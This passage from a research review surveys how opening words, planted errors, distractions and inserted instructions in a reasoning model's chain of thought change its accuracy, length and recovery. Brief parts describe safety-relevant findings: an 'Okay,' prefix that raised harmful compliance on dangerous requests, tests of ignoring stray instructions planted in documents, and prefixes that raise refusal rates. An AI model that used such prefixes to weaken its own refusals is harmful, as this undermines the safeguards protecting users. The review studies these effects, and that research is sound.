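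The blocking experiment shows that the word's influence passes directly to later positions. A further experiment tested how much the token choices at those positions affect the length of the reasoning. The researchers left "First" at the start of the chain, but at the sensitive positions they drew the next token from the model's probabilities after "Okay". The reasoning became 3.7 to 7.9 times as long. Starting with "Okay" and using the probabilities after "First" shortened it by 53% to 90%. For Llama-8B on MATH-500, the researchers changed the probabilities at only 0.8% of positions under the strictest threshold, and the reasoning still became at least 3.7 times as long.

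### How a fading average can hide a lasting effect

These findings are compatible with the steady fading of a prompt's direct influence, because that fading is an average over positions.

An example with invented numbers shows how much such an average can hide. Suppose that every 200 tokens or so, a model reaches a point where it either finishes or checks its work once more. If it checks again with probability $p$, the expected number of further checks is

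$$p + p^2 + p^3 + \dots = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Let $p$ be 0.8 if the chain began with "Okay" and 0.3 if it began with "To". The model then makes an average of 4 more checks (800 tokens) with "Okay" and 0.43 (86 tokens) with "To". Yet the opening word changes the probabilities at only one token in 200. Averaged over all tokens, the change is 0.0025, a quarter of the change from rewording the request in the poem experiment.

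If the word's influence fades by half, the two probabilities become 0.675 and 0.425, and the expected lengths become about 415 and 148 tokens. One chain is still nearly three times as long as the other.

Xiang's Wikipedia passages would not reveal an effect of this kind because they involve no choice between stopping and checking, which a model faces repeatedly in a chain of thought. Once the model has written "Wait", the word stays in the text and can prompt further checking even if the opening no longer has any direct influence.

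This account fits the data, but parts of it remain untested. Liu and colleagues intervened on the sensitive positions as a group, so they can't tell which ones determine the length and which only alter the wording. All three of their models were also trained on the output of the same larger model, DeepSeek-R1, and may share its tendencies.

### Opening words and modes of reasoning

*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues, 2026) traces the link between opening with "Okay" and checking work to the training data. DeepSeek trained these small models on a mixture of text from two larger ones. DeepSeek-R1 backtracks, with phrases such as "let me check" or "alternatively", while DeepSeek-V3 works straight through to the answer. The problem rarely indicates which style should follow, so the first word determines which one the model uses.

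Nguyen and colleagues call such a point a fork in the road, meaning that several continuations are possible and the text so far doesn't contain enough information to choose among them. They built a simple example in which a model has to calculate a target variable at the end of a chain of equations. Two chains lead away from the starting variable, and only one reaches the target. The training solutions always followed the correct chain without explaining why. After training on them, the model chose its first step with high confidence whether the step was right or wrong. When the researchers removed the choice by rewriting the solutions to work backwards from the target, the models quickly became almost perfect.

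Overconfidence at a fork reduces the benefit of giving a model several attempts. Nguyen and colleagues measured pass@$k$, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. As they trained two small models on mathematics, accuracy on a single attempt kept rising, but pass@$k$ for larger $k$ rose and then fell because the attempts had become too alike. They then picked the first token of each attempt at random from the model's eight most likely candidates. This recovered much of the loss and worked better than raising the temperature, especially for 8 to 32 attempts. The models could still solve the problems in other ways, but had stopped choosing the first tokens that led to those solutions.

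The best opening depends on the question. On sums in unusual number systems, such as 6 + 3 in base 7, the models reasoned linearly by default and often went wrong. Starting with "Okay" improved performance by up to 60%. On questions about capital cities, the models tended to deliberate at length and did better when they started with "To". Models can therefore choose a poor opening, and changing it can affect the answer as well as the length of the reasoning.

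### Two tokens that turn a base model into a reasoner

The largest effects on accuracy come from base models, which have learned to continue text but have not been trained further to follow instructions or to reason. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) fixed the first two tokens of such a model's response and let it write the rest, up to 31,744 tokens. For Olmo-3-7B, an open model whose training data are public, the first token was a full stop followed by a blank line, and the second was the word "Okay". Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for a version of the same model trained with reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-14B, the opening "Alright," raised accuracy from 72% to 87%.

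The researchers found these openings without using any correct answers. For each model, they listed the 20 openings it was most likely to produce, sampled 16 solutions to each of 30 problems, and chose the opening whose solutions agreed with one another most often. In a wider test of 500 openings for Olmo-3-7B, the chosen one came within 1.1 percentage points of the best. Its two halves did nearly as well alone, with the blank line scoring 77% and "Okay" 75%. Ten random openings did much worse, scoring between 27% and 47%.

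Part of the gain comes from getting the model to reason at all. Without a fixed opening, Olmo-3-7B often started a new line and wrote "Answer:" and a guess. When the researchers forced that opening, the median response was 5 tokens long and 17% of the answers were correct. When the opening was "To", 57% of the answers were correct and 5% of the responses contained a phrase such as "let me double-check", compared with 97% of the responses that opened with "Okay".

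Extra length doesn't explain the whole gain. The "Okay" opening increased the average response from about 4,800 to 6,700 tokens, but some other openings led to responses twice that long that scored below the model's normal level. The advantage also remained when Wang, Dravid and colleagues cut all responses off at the same length, using limits of 1,000 tokens and up.

### What reinforcement learning changes at the start

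If two tokens can match the result of reinforcement learning, the training may largely teach a model how to begin. In Olmo-3-7B, reinforcement learning raised the probability of the "Okay" opening from 0.14 to 0.65. Wang, Dravid and colleagues then compared next-token probabilities on identical text before and after the training. The probabilities differed most at the first two positions and were similar at later ones.

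They also had one model write the opening and the other continue. The opening here was everything up to the first blank line plus the next two tokens.

| Opening written by | Continuation written by | Correct on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base model | 41.7% |
| Base model | Trained model | 43.7% |
| Trained model | Trained model | 75.1% |
| Trained model | Base model | 77.7% |

Almost all of the difference in accuracy depends on the opening, and very little on which model writes the thousands of tokens after it. This is among the clearest cases in the literature of a durable effect on the final answer. However, the models wrote the continuations freely, so the result doesn't separate the opening's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the text in between.

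Rocha Filho, Zhao and colleagues (2026) turned the same idea into a training method called Prefix-RL in *Parameter-Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Prefix Optimization*. A small model with about a billion parameters reads the question and writes the first 32 tokens of the solution. A much larger model, which the training leaves unchanged, completes it. The small model receives a reward if the final answer is correct, and over time it learns which openings lead to correct answers.

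On MATH-500, this raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 67.4% to 74.4%, and that of a compressed 70-billion-parameter Llama model from 62.0% to 67.8%. The Llama model gained much more on AIME, a difficult American school competition, rising from 32.8% to 49.1%. Openings of 8 to 32 tokens all helped. This is evidence that openings still matter in models far larger than those Liu and colleagues used.

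Rocha Filho and colleagues conclude that at least some of the gains from reinforcement learning come from favouring a better solution strategy. For instance, an opening such as "def solve():" leads to a computer program, while "Step 1" leads to a worked solution in words. But 32 tokens chosen for a particular question can include the first step of the solution as well as a choice of style, so Prefix-RL is weaker evidence than "Okay" that words without content can steer reasoning. *BPPO* (2026) applies a related idea to training the full model. It generates and scores complete responses but learns only from their first tokens.

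### The word "chicken" as a cue for reasoning

In one part of Olmo-3-7B's training data, "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic chains of thought. To test whether this pattern gives the word its effect, Wang, Dravid and colleagues took an earlier version of the model and repeated a late stage of its training on edited text. They replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout 10 billion tokens.

After training on the original data, the model was correct in 2.4% of responses that began with "Chicken", and it was liable to invent a problem about chicken nuggets. After training on the edited data, it was correct in 37.2% of them, about the same as the 38.3% for "Okay" in the same model. Both scores are well below 78% because this training run was a tenth of the normal length. The retrained model would write "Chicken, so I need to factor the expression" and solve the problem, but elsewhere it still used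 the word to mean a bird or a food. In a full-length run, "Chicken" reached 77%.

"Okay" kept its effect even though the edited data no longer contained it, probably because the model had learned the association at an earlier stage. To break that association, the researchers replaced the label "Question:" with "Okay," in short question-and-answer texts. A model trained on these texts responded to "Okay" by writing a new question, and its accuracy fell to 0.2%.

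How often a word opens a chain of thought in the data doesn't predict its effect. "Hmm" opened only 13 of nearly 149,000 chains, yet it worked almost as well as "Okay". The model had presumably learned from other text that "Hmm" also introduces deliberation.

The association can also depend on what comes just before the word. After the same retraining, a second model, SmolLM3-3B, got only 2.4% of answers correct when "Okay" followed a blank line, but still got 25% when the word followed the marker that opens a chain of thought in the model's training data. Olmo-3-7B was similarly sensitive when given harmful requests. Its responses were harmful 42.4% of the time when they began with a space and "Okay," but only 0.2% of the time when a full stop and a blank line replaced the space.

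The effect of an opening word depends on the model and its training history. Wang, Dravid and colleagues found no opening that noticeably helped Llama-3.1-8B.

### How long the cue leaves a mark, and where it has to stand

To see how long the cue's effect remains detectable in Olmo-3-7B's hidden states, Wang, Dravid and colleagues compared the states from its responses with those from about 12,700 training documents. For each response state, they found the ten most similar document states and recorded the share from chains of thought. At the cue, the share was 0.92, compared with 0.59 in responses without the cue. At token 1,016, it was 0.71 with the cue and 0.64 without it.

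The gap had therefore shrunk from 0.33 to 0.07, nearly 80%. Some of that decline may have occurred because half of the responses without the cue were shorter than about 740 tokens and had ended before the last measurement. In those that remained, the model was reasoning at length anyway, so they would naturally resemble responses with the cue. The measurement also mixes the two routes of influence, because the model had written different text with and without the cue.

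The same word improves accuracy only near the start of a response. Wang, Dravid and colleagues inserted "Okay" at the start of different paragraphs. Accuracy was 69% to 71% when the word opened the first or second paragraph and 23% to 30% when it opened the third to sixth, compared with 38% without it. The effect on hidden states also faded faster when the word came later. At the second paragraph, it was still clear 256 tokens afterwards. At the fourth, the hidden states jumped towards those of chains of thought as soon as the word appeared, but within 16 tokens the difference was too small to tell from chance.

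By the fourth paragraph, the model has already written several paragraphs in another style and may have given an answer, so a single word has to outweigh the influence of all that text. At the start of a response there is no earlier response text to outweigh, and the text that follows reinforces the word's effect.

### Accuracy in models that already reason

The same openings add almost nothing to accuracy once a model has learned to reason. On MATH-500, Olmo-3-7B-Think, the reasoning version of Olmo, scored 96.5% normally and 96.4% with "Okay". Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B, with reasoning switched on, stayed at 95.8% and 96.8%. The test left little room for improvement, but the more basic reason is probably that these models already begin in a way that leads to careful reasoning. With reasoning switched off, the two Qwen3 models gained 7 and 6 points from "Okay", and their responses became about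 twice as long.

An opening that leads away from careful reasoning can still lower accuracy. When Wang, Dravid and colleagues started the two Qwen3 models' reasoning with "To", responses shrank to about a third of their usual length, and accuracy fell by 10 points in one model and 7 in the other.

How well a model reasons can also depend on the prompt format. The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model with reinforcement learning, always using the same format. In that format, it scored 89.7% without the "Okay" opening, and adding the opening made no difference. In a different format, its accuracy dropped to 54.3%, and adding the opening raised it to 92.4%.

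## Experiments that start the reasoning with an error or an irrelevant thought

Researchers have planted wrong calculations, false facts and thoughts about other problems in models' reasoning to measure how often a model recovers, meaning that it still reaches the right answer. The results look contradictory. In one experiment, a planted error cut a model's accuracy from 95% to 29%, while in another, most models recovered almost every time. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in experimental design.

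### A wrong first step

Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, sampled 64 chains of thought for each of 60 AIME problems. They defined the first step as everything up to the first "Alternatively", a word that usually introduces a new approach. To see which answer that step led to, they ended the reasoning there and had the model answer immediately. In R1-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, 79.7% of the chains reached the right final answer when this early answer was right, compared with 39.7% when it was wrong.

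This is only a correlation. Harder problems produce more wrong first steps and more wrong final answers, so the two would occur together even if the first step had no effect. To reduce this problem, Liao and colleagues dropped questions that the model always or never solved, and sorted the rest into three levels of difficulty. In R1-Qwen-7B, the gap was still 33 to 43 points within each level. In Qwen3-8B, the overall gap was much smaller (68.5% against 56.7%), and it shrank to about 5 points within each level, so difficulty accounts for more than half of the gap in that model.

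The first step can also run to several paragraphs and contain most of a solution. If it already leads to the right answer, little of the problem is left to solve in the rest of the chain.

Liao and colleagues also used early text to decide which chains to finish. They generated the first 512 tokens of 64 chains, scored them with a separate model, completed the best 16 and took the most common answer. Across six models, this method was 0.9 to 3.3 points more accurate than using 16 unselected chains. The first 512 tokens therefore help predict how a chain will end, although voting among 16 answers probably hides some of the difference between good and bad starts.

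To test for cause and effect, the researchers supplied the first step themselves. They took the solution a model had written at the end of a correct run and removed the sentences that revealed the answer. In the wrong version, they also changed the answer by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared in the working. They then placed the text at the start of the reasoning, added "Alternatively" and let the model continue. In one geometry problem, the solution correctly finds a length of 100/13, then adds 100 and 13. The sum is 113 in the correct version and 103 in the wrong one.

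| Model | Accuracy after the correct version | Accuracy after the wrong version | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 95.4% | 64.4% | 31.0 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 94.8% | 28.5% | 66.3 |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 100% | 85.8% | 14.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 96.0% | 46.6% | 49.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.4% | 37.0% | 34.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100% | 74.7% | 25.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 100% | 78.7% | 21.3 |

The error had a large effect on every model. The biggest models did best, but the 7-billion-parameter model did far worse than the 1.5-billion-parameter one. Qwen3-8B gave a wrong answer 29% of the time even after the correct version, so it sometimes abandoned a correct solution.

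These results don't tell us much about short, neutral prefixes. The planted text is a nearly complete solution in which almost every line is correct and supports the conclusion. The model only has to decide whether to accept it, so the experiment mainly measures how often a model rechecks an existing solution. After a prefix like "Okay", the model still has the whole problem to solve.

### Spotting an unhelpful thought and recovering from it

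Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, planted four kinds of text in models' reasoning. Uninformative thoughts are filler, such as "I know the answer to this." Irrelevant thoughts address a different question, such as one about photosynthesis when the task is about a polynomial. Misdirecting thoughts solve a slightly altered question, such as finding $p(6)$ instead of $p(8)$. Incorrect thoughts address the right question but reach a wrong answer.

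The researchers first showed each thought to a model and asked whether it helped with the question. The models, which had 7 to 70 billion parameters, were good at this except when the thought was incorrect, and the larger ones identified irrelevant thoughts almost perfectly. But when the researchers put the same thoughts at the start of the reasoning, accuracy fell for every kind of thought. In the worst case, the model lost 92% of its original accuracy.

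Models can thus recognise a bad thought when asked about it and still follow it when it appears in their own reasoning. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found a similar gap for errors. Models often failed to correct mistakes in their own output that they did correct when the same mistakes came from outside. This "blind spot" averaged 64.5% across models and was 41.4% in Claude Sonnet 4. According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), adding the word "Wait" reduces the blind spot by 89.3%, which suggests that the models could have corrected these errors but didn't.

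Yang and colleagues read 30 responses in which the 70-billion-parameter model failed after a short irrelevant thought. In 28 of them, the model continued with the wrong problem. It checked its work at least once in 29 of the 30, but only the steps within that problem. They also read 30 successes. In 16, the model identified during its reasoning that it was working on the wrong question. In nine, it solved the right question only after the reasoning had ended, and in the other five it got the answer by chance.

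Larger models did worse than smaller ones when the irrelevant thought was short. When the reasoning started with only the first 10% of such a thought, the smallest model was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest. With the full thought, size made little difference. The pattern also appeared in two other families of models. The larger models tended more strongly to continue whatever line of thought they were given, but the experiment doesn't show why.

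Adding "But wait, let me think again." after the planted text raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points when that text was an incorrect thought or a full-length misdirecting one. Even so, accuracy in these cases reached at most about half its normal level. Telling the model in the prompt to look out for mistakes had almost no effect.

### Interrupting reasoning that is going well

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, let nine models begin the reasoning themselves. They chose 600 mathematics problems that every model had solved, along with 231 science and 326 logic problems selected in the same way. They cut each model's correct chain of thought after about 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length and made one of seven changes:

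- **Harmless changes:** a correct next step written by another model, or a paraphrase of all the reasoning so far.
- **Noise:** random characters scattered through the latest step, or a paragraph from Wikipedia in its place.
- **Misleading text:** a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, or the opening of a thought about something else.

Each model continued every altered chain eight times, and the researchers counted a problem as solved if at least five of the eight answers were right. By this measure, recovery was nearly complete in most cases. Recovery was weakest in the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, and early changes to the chain did more harm than later ones.

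The models often explicitly rejected the planted text. After a Wikipedia paragraph about slavery in the United States, one model wrote "Wait, hold on, that's about slavery and the Civil War" and returned to its problem about a two-digit number. In undisturbed reasoning, about 15% of sentences expressed this kind of doubt. The share rose sharply after an interruption and returned to normal within about five sentences.

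Doubt was slightly more common in chains that ended with the right answer, but this doesn't prove that doubt caused the recovery. To test this, von Recum and colleagues forced the models to write "Wait" after each change on the logic problems. When the change was an unrelated thought inserted 10% of the way through, this raised the share of solved problems by 20.5 percentage points. For the other six changes at the same position, the gain was at most 3.2 points, and after a wrong step it was less than 1.

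The gain of 20.5 points also means the models had solved fewer than 80% of these problems, on average, without the extra "Wait". An unrelated thought near the start, the condition most like Yang and colleagues' experiment, hurt performance considerably here too.

Repeated errors had little effect on the stronger models. The researchers inserted up to five wrong steps into each model's reasoning on the logic problems, letting the model write a paragraph between them. QwQ-32B was still right 99.1% of the time after five errors. The smallest model's accuracy fell from 63.4% after one error to 45.6% after five.

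They also had one model continue another's interrupted chain of reasoning. QwQ-32B solved 97.1% of the problems when it took over from the smallest model, while the smallest model solved only 67.1% when the roles were reversed. In the similar experiment by Wang, Dravid and colleagues, the opening mattered far more than the model that continued it. But their two models were versions of the same one and could both reason well after a good opening, whereas QwQ-32B and the smallest model differ greatly in ability.

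### Distractions and help from other reasoning

In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) inserted a distraction at different points in a model's reasoning, from the very start to 80% of the way through. The distraction was the first fifth of the model's own reasoning on a different problem, introduced by "Wait. Let me think". The style was therefore familiar, but a model that followed the distraction would answer the wrong question.

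On 200 mathematics problems that all 15 models solved in eight out of eight attempts, the models recovered 74.9% of the time on average, compared with 59.1% on programming problems. Scores on ordinary tests predicted recovery poorly. AM-Thinking-32B had the highest average score on the mathematics tests, 82.6%, but recovered only 33.4% of the time, while Qwen3-1.7B scored 59.9% and recovered 98.4% of the time.

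Recovery averaged 56% across the 15 models when the distraction came at the start, 77% when it came after a fifth of the original reasoning, and 81% when it came after four fifths. Li and Goyal suspected that models need the beginning of their reasoning because they usually restate the question there. When they kept the model's first paragraph and put the distraction after it, recovery rose to 85%.

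The two runs in that comparison may have differed in some other way. Recovery also changed at later positions, by as much as 34 points in one model, even though the text before the distraction should already have included the first paragraph.

The position of a distraction seems to matter more than its length. When Li and Goyal doubled the length of the distraction at the start on a harder set of problems, average recovery fell only from 37% to 33%. Position has the opposite effect when a chain goes wrong on its own. In the examples in *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026), continuations from early points in failed chains often succeeded, while those from late points rarely did.

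Li and Goyal also planted correct reasoning. They chose problems that a model solved at most once in eight attempts and started its reasoning with 20% to 80% of a stronger model's chain of thought. On a shared set of hard mathematics problems, no model then solved more than 9.2%. Some of the planted chains contained the right answer, but the models often rejected it. The unfamiliar style doesn't explain these failures, because the models' accuracy was 98% or more when they were given the same kind of help on problems they could already solve.

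A correct start helps much less when the model can't finish the solution. The base models that made large gains when started with "Okay" could already solve many of the problems, which helps explain the improvement.

How well a model recovers depends partly on its training. Li and Goyal trained small models on only correct reasoning chains from three larger ones. The models trained on chains from AM-Thinking-32B recovered less often than the others, although they did about equally well on an ordinary test. Reinforcement learning then removed this disadvantage.

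### Why the experiments disagree

Several of these studies tested R1-Qwen-7B. The table shows how widely its results varied across three of them.

| Study | Planted text | What came before it | Problems | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | Nearly complete solution with a wrong answer | Nothing | AIME | 28.5% |
| Li and Goyal | Start of its reasoning on another problem | Nothing | Mathematics, solved by all models | 48.5% |
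| Li and Goyal | Start of its reasoning on another problem | 40% of its own correct reasoning | Mathematics, solved by all models | 79.0% |
| von Recum and colleagues | One wrong step | 30% of its own correct reasoning | Logic, solved by all models | 94.2% |

The two rows from Li and Goyal differ only in how much of the model's own reasoning came first, and that difference raised recovery by 30 points. Von Recum and colleagues always kept at least some of the model's own reasoning, except when they paraphrased it. Yang and colleagues kept none of it, as did Liao and colleagues when they planted a solution.

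The experiments also differ in how much text they plant. A model can easily discard a single wrong step because the correct reasoning before it is still available. Yang and colleagues' full-length thoughts were complete chains that ended with an answer, so there was little need for further reasoning.

The choice of problems also has a large effect. Li and Goyal repeated their test on problems that each model had solved once but might not solve every time. Average recovery was 54%, versus 75% on problems that every model always solved, though some of the extra failures would have happened without any distraction. Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that all nine models, including the smallest, had solved, so most were probably easy for the larger ones.

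In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) directly tested the role of task difficulty. They changed one step in correct solutions by Gemma-2-9B, a model without special training in reasoning, and had the model continue from there. The error led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, 22.3% on a test of general knowledge and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. When they changed only numbers or arithmetic operations, the rate was still 16 times as high on a harder arithmetic task as on GSM8K. The task mattered far more than the type of error. Errors led to wrong answers less often in R1-Qwen-7B, which was trained to reason at length.

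Recovery from planted errors on solvable problems may therefore overstate how well models recover from their own mistakes, which tend to occur on problems they find hard. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that on MATH-500, reasoning models recovered from 40.8% of the mistakes they made without interference, while ordinary chat models recovered from 17.8% of theirs.

The scoring rule can make recovery look more complete than it is. Suppose each continuation has an independent probability $p$ of being correct. The probability that at least five of eight are correct, as von Recum and colleagues required, is

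$$\sum_{k=5}^{8}\binom{8}{k}p^k(1-p)^{8-k}$$

If $p$ is 0.8, this comes to 0.94, so a model that gets one continuation in five wrong would still pass on 94% of the problems. The repeated-error results, including the 94.2% in the table, are plain averages, so this doesn't affect them.

The measured recovery rate also depends on whether researchers score the reasoning or the final answer. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 in the reasoning. In one example, the reasoning concluded $20, but the model then gave the correct answer, $18. On GSM8K, three models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output gave the correct answer after reasoning to a wrong one in 55% to 78% of cases, and openly corrected the error in fewer than 6%. A researcher who read only the reasoning would count most of these recoveries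 as failures.

Silent corrections may occur because the model ignores its reasoning and solves the problem again in the answer. To test this, Phan and colleagues hid the question, leaving the model only the faulty reasoning to work from. In another test, they made the answer begin with "Based on my thinking above". Silent corrections still occurred in both tests. Qwen3-4B was more likely to correct the error openly, which it did in 42.7% of cases on GSM8K and 81.9% on MATH-500.

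### When the answer survives but the reasoning gets longer

A model can recover the right answer but use many more tokens to reach it. Von Recum and colleagues compared the length of each altered chain, not counting the planted text, with the length of the original. They report increases of more than 200% for some changes, but a few models strongly affect the averages. The table therefore gives the median of the nine models next to the result for Phi-4-reasoning-plus, the most extreme case for most of the changes.

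| Change to the reasoning | Median change in length | Phi-4-reasoning-plus |
|---|---|---|
| Correct step by another model | +6% | +404% |
| Wrong step | +16% | +390% |
| Random characters | +18% | +502% |
| Invented fact | +20% | +392% |
| Unrelated thought | +35% | +441% |
| Wikipedia paragraph | +158% | +625% |
| Paraphrase | −37% | +331% |

Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrote about five times as much even after a correct step, so most of its extra length can't come from recovering from an error. In a typical model, a wrong step increased the number of tokens by about a sixth, while a Wikipedia paragraph more than doubled it. The burst of doubt after an interruption lasted only about five sentences, which is too short to explain such a large increase. The models presumably also repeated work or tried other approaches, but the researchers didn't measure this.

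These interruptions mostly have a lasting effect on the length of the reasoning. But Liao and colleagues' planted solutions and Yang and colleagues' irrelevant thoughts often changed the answer itself. Paraphrasing usually made the reasoning shorter and reduced accuracy more consistently than any other change, although most models still solved most of the problems.

The paraphrases were meant to change only the wording, so of the seven changes they are the closest to a neutral prefix. They removed many expressions of doubt, and the models kept writing in the more confident style. Over the next 20 sentences, 7.6% expressed doubt, half the normal rate. Unlike the burst of doubt after an error, this change lasted more than a few sentences. The change in style may not fully explain the loss of accuracy, because an automated check found that 7 of 100 mathematics paraphrases had also changed the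 reasoning.

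## Experiments that start the reasoning with an instruction or a hint

Researchers have also started models' reasoning with instructions about format, safety, reasoning length and the meaning of everyday words. Most of these instructions change the final answer or the length of the reasoning, but the size of the effect varies greatly with the model and task.

### The same reminder in the prompt and in the reasoning

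Only a few formatting tokens separate the end of the prompt from the start of the reasoning, so the two places are almost equally far from the answer. If a sentence works better in one than in the other, distance can't be the main reason. The two places differ in apparent source, since text in the reasoning reads as the model's own.

*Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* compared instructions in the prompt with instructions in the reasoning on several tasks. One task used about 500 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum length. GPT-4o wrote a reminder of each prompt's requirements, and the researchers put it in the prompt, in the reasoning (worded in the first person), or in both.

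Another task tested whether models ignore stray instructions, such as the sentence "Tell me what a book is primarily made of" in meeting notes the model has to summarise. In a third task, the researchers asked models to reason less on the MATH-500 problems. The table gives the average change compared with a prompt without a reminder, across six models for the first two tasks and three for the last.

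| Task | Reminder in the prompt | Reminder in the reasoning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting every requirement | +3.9 points | +5.0 points | +5.7 points |
| Ignoring stray instructions | +8.2 points | +10.0 points | +18.2 points |
| Length of the reasoning | −13% | −17% | −32% |

The reminder worked slightly better in the reasoning than in the prompt, but most of the gain came from having a reminder at all. On the first task, putting it in the reasoning instead of the prompt improved the average score by about one point, or roughly five of the task's prompts. However, QwQ-32B, the only one of the six models not trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, ignored more stray instructions when the reminder was in the prompt. The reminder also shortened that model's reasoning more when it was in the prompt, by 12% compared with 4%.

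The last row is direct evidence of a lasting effect. Without a reminder, these models reasoned for 3,100 to 3,900 tokens on average. In the two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, the opening "I need to solve it without thinking too much" shortened the reasoning by almost a quarter, and accuracy fell by less than a point. But an opening word that contains no instruction can have as large an effect, as Liu and colleagues' swap of "Okay" for "To" showed on the same problems.

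The researchers suggest that the reasoning is a better place for the instruction than the prompt because models attend mostly to their own reasoning. Their evidence comes from only one dangerous request to R1-Qwen-14B, with "You are a safe assistant." in the prompt or "I am a safe assistant." in the reasoning. In the model's final layer, later tokens attended much more to the sentence in the reasoning.

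This doesn't establish the explanation, because attention weights are a poor guide to influence and the two runs differed greatly in length. When the sentence was in the reasoning, the model declined almost at once, so every later token was close to that sentence. The model reasoned at length when the sentence was in the prompt, and so had far more text to attend to.

The grammatical person of the instruction makes little difference. Replacing "I am a helpful, respectful, and honest assistant" with "You are..." changed the rate at which R1-Qwen-32B declined unsafe requests by less than four points. In one example, the model continued in the second person for a sentence and then switched back to "I".

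### Which instructions survive

*Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) tested whether models follow instructions when the prompt also contains another task. When that task was an arithmetic problem, compliance fell by 50 points for a DeepSeek model told how to end its response and for a Llama model asked to use JSON, a structured data format. But models still followed bans on commas or particular words almost 100% of the time.

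The study attributes the failures to delay. By the end of a response, the model has written hundreds of tokens about the problem, and the instruction has become less prominent. A more prominent prompt format improved compliance by 13 to 21 points when the distraction was a long news article.

The two routes of influence suggest another reason for the difference, though the study did not test it. A ban on commas applies from the first sentence, and each sentence without commas is an example for the next. An instruction to end with a certain phrase changes nothing until the end, so the text in between doesn't reinforce it, and the instruction depends on the prompt's direct influence, which fades.

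### Wording and the search for better prefixes

Wording can change both the strength of an effect and its side effects. In *Thinking Intervention*, a longer safety sentence that also told R1-Qwen-32B to check whether the request was dangerous raised the share of unsafe requests the model declined by about 10 percentage points. It also lowered the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests the model complied with by more than 10 points.

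How much the short sentence helped depended on what the model had already learned. In one test, it raised the refusal rate on unsafe requests by more than 40 percentage points in models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. In a version of R1-Qwen-32B with extra safety training, it added only 3 to 5 points. Similarly, the "Okay" opening helped base models a great deal but barely helped reasoning models.

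In *ThinkPilot*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) automated the choice of wording with an evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies a set of candidate instructions and keeps those that work best. A list of reasoning behaviours guides the variations. For R1-Qwen-32B, the resulting prefixes reduced the score on StrongREJECT, a test of compliance with harmful requests, from 27.0% to 0.7%. Li and colleagues also report better instruction-following and a better balance between accuracy and length.

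These results show how much a good prefix can achieve, but they provide little evidence about typical prefixes, because the search selected prefixes that worked well. They also show that the best behaviour varies by task, so a prefix that helps with mathematics may be a poor choice for safety.

### A sentence about what the speaker means

People who hear "Some boys play" usually conclude that not all of them do, though the sentence is literally true even if every boy plays. Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, studied how reasoning affects which of these two readings a model chooses. In 30 of 40 open models, reasoning made the literal reading of "some" or "or" more common.

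This shift happens well into the reasoning. Kou and colleagues cut Qwen3-8B's reasoning at different points and made the model answer immediately. It chose the everyday reading of "some" 36% of the time with no reasoning, 52% after 128 tokens and 1% at the end. Qwen3-32B showed no early rise, but most of its fall also came after token 128. An opening sentence meant to preserve the everyday reading must therefore still influence the model much later in the reasoning.

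The researchers tested such a sentence, 26 tokens long, about what the speaker intended to convey. They compared it with two control sentences of the same length, because any 26 extra tokens might change the reasoning. The neutral control was an instruction to reason carefully, step by step, and the logic control was an instruction to check what the words strictly entail.

The table shows how often the models chose the everyday reading. Except in the "No reasoning" column, each model reasoned to its normal end. The last column is the share of the loss that the intent sentence recovered:

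$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{R_{\text{intent}} - R_{\text{normal}}}{R_{\text{none}} - R_{\text{normal}}}$$

Here $R$ is the percentage of everyday readings with the intent sentence, with normal reasoning and with no reasoning.

| Model and word | No reasoning | Normal reasoning | Neutral sentence | Logic sentence | Intent sentence | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, "some" | 29.5 | 0.0 | 2.6 | 9.0 | 12.8 | 43% |
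| Qwen3-8B, "or" | 37.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 15.2 | 39% |
| Qwen3-32B, "some" | 65.4 | 15.4 | 10.3 | 9.0 | 29.5 | 28% |
| Qwen3-32B, "or" | 55.6 | 8.1 | 6.1 | 8.1 | 26.3 | 38% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, "some" | 39.7 | 1.3 | 11.5 | 5.1 | 44.9 | 114% |

The intent sentence beat both controls in every row, so its content mattered, not just its length. Even with the sentence, though, the two Qwen3 models lost more than half of their everyday readings when they reasoned. The sentence fully made up for the loss only in the newer Qwen3.5-9B.

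Before the main experiments, Kou and colleagues preregistered a prediction that the intent sentence would recover at least half of the loss, that the neutral sentence would recover less, and that accuracy on indirect answers, such as "I wore gloves" in reply to a question about fingerprints, would fall by no more than one point. They judged the prediction partly met, because the effect was specific to the intent sentence but smaller than predicted. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy on indirect answers also fell from 83.5% to 78.2% with the intent sentence and to 77.5% with the neutral one, so adding any sentence probably causes the drop.

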